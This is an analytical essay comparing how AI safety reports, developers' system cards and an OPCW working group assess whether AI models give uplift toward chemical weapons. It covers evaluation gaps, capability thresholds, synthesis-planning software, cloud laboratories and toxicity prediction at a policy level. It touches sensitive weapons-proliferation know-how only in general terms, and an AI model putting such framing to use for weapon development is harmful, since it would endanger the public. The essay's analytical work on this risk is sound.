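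Bengio and colleagues also worried that evaluators judged tools and abilities one at a time rather than assessing the overall risk that someone develops and uses a weapon. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by having participants plan the whole chain from getting materials to carrying out the attack. But they did not test the model together with specialised chemistry software, which made a large difference to GPT-4 in the ChemCrow study. Shanghai AI Lab left out combinations of language models and biological tools because no standard test existed. Reflection AI's two DNA tasks test a model with tools, but its report includes no equivalent chemical tasks.

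### What do developers report about chemistry now?

The 2025 report had to rely on some scores without details of the tests. Researchers have since proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, its developers found that no model report met the criteria.

Developers also set different warning lines. Shanghai AI Lab has a numerical line for chemistry, which it describes as preliminary, that combines WMDP, two tests of toxicity knowledge and two tests of refusal. Most models it tested crossed the line, so the lab could not rule out that they needed stronger safeguards. But because the formula combines knowledge with refusal, a model that is poor at predicting toxicity can still cross the line, largely by refusing too little.

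Reflection AI asks whether a model materially changes the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It rated Beam's chemical and biological risks both "Limited". OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent covers biology and chemistry together.

Anthropic also combines the two fields. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher threshold, CB-2, covers new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In chemistry, this classification implies more uplift than Gupta and colleagues could measure, though they tested a different model and Anthropic's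 wording allows for caution.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's judgement rests on chemistry. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives one verdict for chemistry and biology together, and says the company released the model with "expanded biological safeguards". It reports an improvement in long conversations about biological weapons but no matching result for chemical ones. Anthropic also emphasised biology in its earlier *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which built its threat models around biological risks and listed tests that included virology, DNA screening and a trial on acquiring bioweapons.

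The same question applies to the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Well-resourced attackers also have the most use for a new chemical agent, since they could hire chemists to make it. Yet the newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, introduced in May 2026, requires a model to design RNA sequences, which is a biological task.

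## How did outside experts and later editions respond?

The press responded first. On 29 January 2025, the day the report was published, the Associated Press said in *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* that AI makes it easier to learn how to create biological or chemical weapons, because models can provide step-by-step plans. It added that it was "unclear how well they capture the practical challenges" of weaponising and delivering the agents. Other outlets reprinted the story, and Carrier Management (2025), a magazine for insurers, kept the caveat in its 4 February version.

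The news story changed the caveat's meaning. In the 2025 report, "they" refers to the simulated production and delivery tests on which one model had scored so well, but in the news story it seems to refer to the plans. Readers still got the roughly correct impression that a plan isn't a weapon, but they missed the report's point that a high test score may mean little.

Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* also mentions chemical weapons. It repeats the claim that AI-written guides to making pathogens and toxins can surpass PhD-level expertise, but adds that the process remains "technically complex" and that the guides' usefulness to novices is uncertain. Milmo's (2025) Guardian article, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, opens with a list of threats that includes biological weapons but not chemical ones.

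Neither the Associated Press nor Computer Weekly quotes a chemist or a weapons specialist, and neither mentions that the comparison with PhDs came from biology tests. The second omission is understandable, since the report's own wording covers both chemical and biological weapons.

At least one group of researchers has since used the report's chemical claims as a starting point. Shanghai AI Lab cites "Bengio et al., 2025", apparently the same report, when it writes that AI could help identify new toxic compounds, improve synthesis routes or evade detection, but it does not test those claims there.

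### The OPCW's working group

The OPCW, the organisation that implements the chemical weapons treaty, covered the subject in much more detail in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though not as a response to the report. A temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries met during 2025 and published the paper in March 2026. They included academic chemists, an Austrian military specialist, and staff from Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, a company that makes synthesis-planning software. The group therefore knew the tools well, though some members also had a commercial interest in them.

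The working group does not cite the International AI Safety Report in its text, 143 footnotes or annexes, though it describes the AI safety summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The two assessments are best read as independent, which makes the points on which they agree more interesting.

Much of the OPCW document is about how the organisation could use AI, for example to process governments' declarations, identify unknown samples and train inspectors. The parts on misuse cover software that plans syntheses, laboratories that run with few or no people, and models that predict how toxic a molecule is.

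#### Synthesis planning and tacit knowledge

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients. AI tools for this learn reaction rules from records of past experiments and can propose routes with several steps. The working group writes that making chemical warfare agents illicitly has historically required precursors, special equipment, suppliers, and a lot of tacit knowledge for troubleshooting, improving and scaling up a process. It concludes that AI can now make a synthesis easier to plan and shorten the search for a workable route.

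This conclusion does not cover getting the ingredients or the equipment. The evidence for it is also thin, because the group cites only a 2022 paper on a chemistry model called Chemformer. The group ran no trial in which people used planning tools, and describes none by anyone else. The 2025 report's inference from ChemCrow has the same weakness.

The OPCW group, like Bengio and colleagues, relies on biology when it discusses tacit knowledge. It writes that automation and AI may "deskill" complex tasks, and that people with limited technical backgrounds may gain access to sophisticated chemical capabilities. It cites a paper on AI and synthetic biology for both points. Chemistry reviews do support its more modest observation that software is taking over some of the work of choosing synthesis routes and reaction conditions.

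The group puts more weight on practical skill when it discusses the OPCW's own inspectors. It recommends training them in virtual reality, but says that sampling and decontamination still require hands-on practice and that nothing virtual can replace exercises with real chemical warfare agents. If practical experience matters this much for handling these chemicals safely, it probably matters for producing them too, although inspecting a site is a different job from making a weapon.

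#### Laboratories without chemists

The working group distinguishes cloud laboratories from self-driving ones. In a cloud laboratory, the customer sends digital instructions and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. RAND researchers had identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. A self-driving laboratory also chooses the next experiment by itself, using the results of the last one.

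Both matter to the OPCW because governments have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A customer who designs a molecule on one platform and has it made on another may never buy or handle the chemicals or equipment. The group writes that monitoring purchases may then give "only a partial picture", and that checks on who logs in and what they order will become more important.

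That is a good argument for watching these laboratories, but it doesn't show that they have made chemical weapons easier to get. A cloud laboratory's provider still has to obtain the ingredients and can refuse the job, so using one can add a check that a private workshop doesn't have. The working group acknowledges that digital records could improve transparency, depending on how providers run their systems. It also cites a review that found the safety and security concerns manageable with proactive measures, and says automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research.

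#### Predicting toxicity

The OPCW group is more confident about specialised prediction models. It cites a 2018 study in which software averaged 87% on nine toxicity tests, measured by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic chemicals. Repeated animal tests agreed with each other 81% of the time. Language models did much worse in Shanghai AI Lab's test of molecular toxicity. The tests differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the group's view that specialised tools deserve attention.

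The method behind the 87% figure compares a chemical with similar ones whose effects are already known, so it should be least reliable for molecules unlike any in its data. The figure therefore doesn't show that software can reliably find new weapons. The group notes that little public information exists about the nerve agents that member states added to the treaty's strictest list in 2020. It wants the OPCW to use AI to estimate these agents' properties, and expert laboratories to validate such models before anyone relies on them.

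The working group nonetheless writes that people with limited chemistry training could increasingly use public prediction tools to pick out toxic molecules. The main study it cites on misuse, by Urbina and colleagues, involved professional users.

#### What it recommends

The group makes 16 recommendations, of which five deal most directly with misuse:

- The OPCW should keep monitoring AI, through regular assessments and meetings of experts.
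- It should build the expertise to evaluate automated laboratories, and run exercises on how people might use them.
- It should keep a list of companies that offer AI synthesis planning, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and make these companies aware of the treaty.
- It should draw up a list of signs of misuse for national authorities.
- It should use AI to look for dangerous molecules and gaps in the treaty's lists before someone else finds them.

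The suggested signs of misuse include making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors. The group points out that misuse can also be accidental. Most of these signs would be hard to interpret, because drug companies also make new molecules quickly and have good reasons to keep their queries private. Somebody has to judge whether the purpose is legitimate, as under the treaty's general purpose criterion.

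The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI, so it can only ask companies to check their users and screen requests. The 16 recommendations don't include a trial comparing people with and without AI, which is a missed opportunity because few organisations are better placed than the OPCW to design one for chemistry.

### Chatbots or chemistry software?

The two assessments differ most on which tools to worry about. Bengio and colleagues focus on language models and treat specialised design tools as mainly helpful to experts.

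The OPCW's working group starts its analysis with chemistry software. It lists language models among the technologies that people could misuse, but discusses them mostly as office tools that can translate, summarise and answer inspectors' questions. Its glossary, which the group says it wrote with help from AI, defines a large language model as a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules" to imitate human experts. That definition describes an expert system, a much older technology.

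The OPCW's emphasis seems right for trained chemists, who already understand the vocabulary. ChemCrow showed how much GPT-4 gained from specialised software. The chatbot matters more for novices, because it may be the only part of the system they can use. This distinction is becoming less important as agents operate the software for users. Both assessments identify this trend, but the OPCW group gives no source for its statement that agents can now coordinate several stages of chemical design by themselves.

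### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Bengio and colleagues and the OPCW group both treat the need for practical skill as a real barrier that technology might lower. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this barrier was never as high as safety assessments assume. RAND published their paper in December 2025, after an earlier version came out in June.

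Brent and McKelvey's main example, from chemistry, is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who carried out complex syntheses to make an explosive he used in 2011. They also review attempts to write down every step of constructing a virus. They conclude that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that a language model can therefore teach it. To test this, they talked with three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

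The Norwegian case is useful because it involves someone who actually made an explosive. But an explosive is not a chemical weapon under the treaty, since it injures people by blast rather than poisoning. Someone making toxic agents has to avoid being poisoned and then disperse the product effectively, and the case covers neither problem. It is also a single success, and failed attempts are rarely written up as case studies.

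The case is also weak evidence about AI, because he managed without it. If a determined amateur could learn enough from the sources available in 2011, skill was a weaker barrier than many people thought, but a chatbot may also add less. Brent and McKelvey would need to show that AI lets people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and they can't show that with conversations with a model.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) contains an earlier version of this objection. It says information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, because someone still has to test and release a physical product. It also acknowledges that no detailed studies had connected better information to greater risk across the whole chain, so neither side had much evidence then.

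The strongest evidence against Brent and McKelvey's argument is now the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which newer models made no significant difference to novices' performance. If written guidance could replace practical skill as readily as Brent and McKelvey suggest, the models should have helped more.

That reply doesn't settle the matter, because a trial measures how a group of volunteers does on average, and the Norwegian was one unusually persistent man working towards an attack. AI could help a few people like him even if it did little for most. The trial was also in biology, so the debate about chemical weapons relies on evidence from a case involving an explosive and from experiments with living material.

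### Can pandemic tests stand in for chemical ones?

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) makes the clearest case against assessing chemical risk through biology, though it does not mention the 2025 report. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, published the article in TIME on 12 February 2026.

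Some outside experts argue that AI companies and their advisers have focused on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, while neglecting states, organised groups and other weapons. Making and using sarin takes entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus, so chemical weapons need their own tests, as do explosives and diseases that don't spread between people. Some companies publish test results on pandemic risks without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical attack.

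This is largely right, and OpenAI's and Reflection AI's publications fit the description well. But Hersman and Nelson offer no test results of their own, so they show that the risk is under-examined, not that it is high.

They also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack may be practicing for a later biological one. That is possible, but they give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo moved from biological weapons to sarin. Testing AI models for chemical weapons risks is worthwhile even if this argument is wrong.

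As a remedy, Hersman and Nelson propose that governments and companies share what they know. Companies lack classified intelligence about who wants these weapons, and governments lack data about how models work and how suspicious users behave. Hersman and Nelson want joint teams of people with security clearances who can see both. This would address the secrecy that Bengio and colleagues complained about, but only for the people on the teams, and the public would probably learn little more than it does now.

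### The later editions

Bengio remained Chair of the series, with new lead writers. At first, the series still focused more on biological than chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report*'s First Key Update, a shorter document from October 2025, covers areas where the evidence had changed most since January. Its section on weapons is headed "Biological risk". Chemical weapons do come up in the highlights, which report that several leading developers had added safeguards against misuse of their models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

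Chemistry features more in the update's account of what AI can do. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, had risen from under 5% for models from early 2024 to about 26% by August 2025, and the update uses a chemistry question as its example. It also mentions progress on a set of graduate-level science questions that includes chemistry. These are general tests, and a model can improve on them without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon, but the results suggest that the poor opinion of o1-preview's chemistry in 2024 was becoming outdated.

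In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* restored chemical weapons to the heading, which is now "Biological and chemical risks". The claims under that heading are more careful than those of the first edition. The 2025 summary said that AI was lowering some barriers to both kinds of weapon, while the 2026 key points say that AI can provide detailed information relevant to developing them. The 2026 claim is easier to defend for chemistry because it doesn't assume that the information makes a practical difference.

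The second edition also narrowed the comparison with experts, which in 2025 had covered both chemical and biological weapons. It says that AI matches or exceeds experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but makes no such claim about chemical weapons. This is in effect a correction, although the key points don't present it as one.

The other evidence in those key points is still about biology. Besides the developers' safeguards, it covers AI agents that can operate biological tools and laboratory equipment, and the large share of biological tools that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that "substantial uncertainty remains" about the overall level of biological and chemical risk, partly because production still faces material barriers and partly because uplift studies are hard to run.
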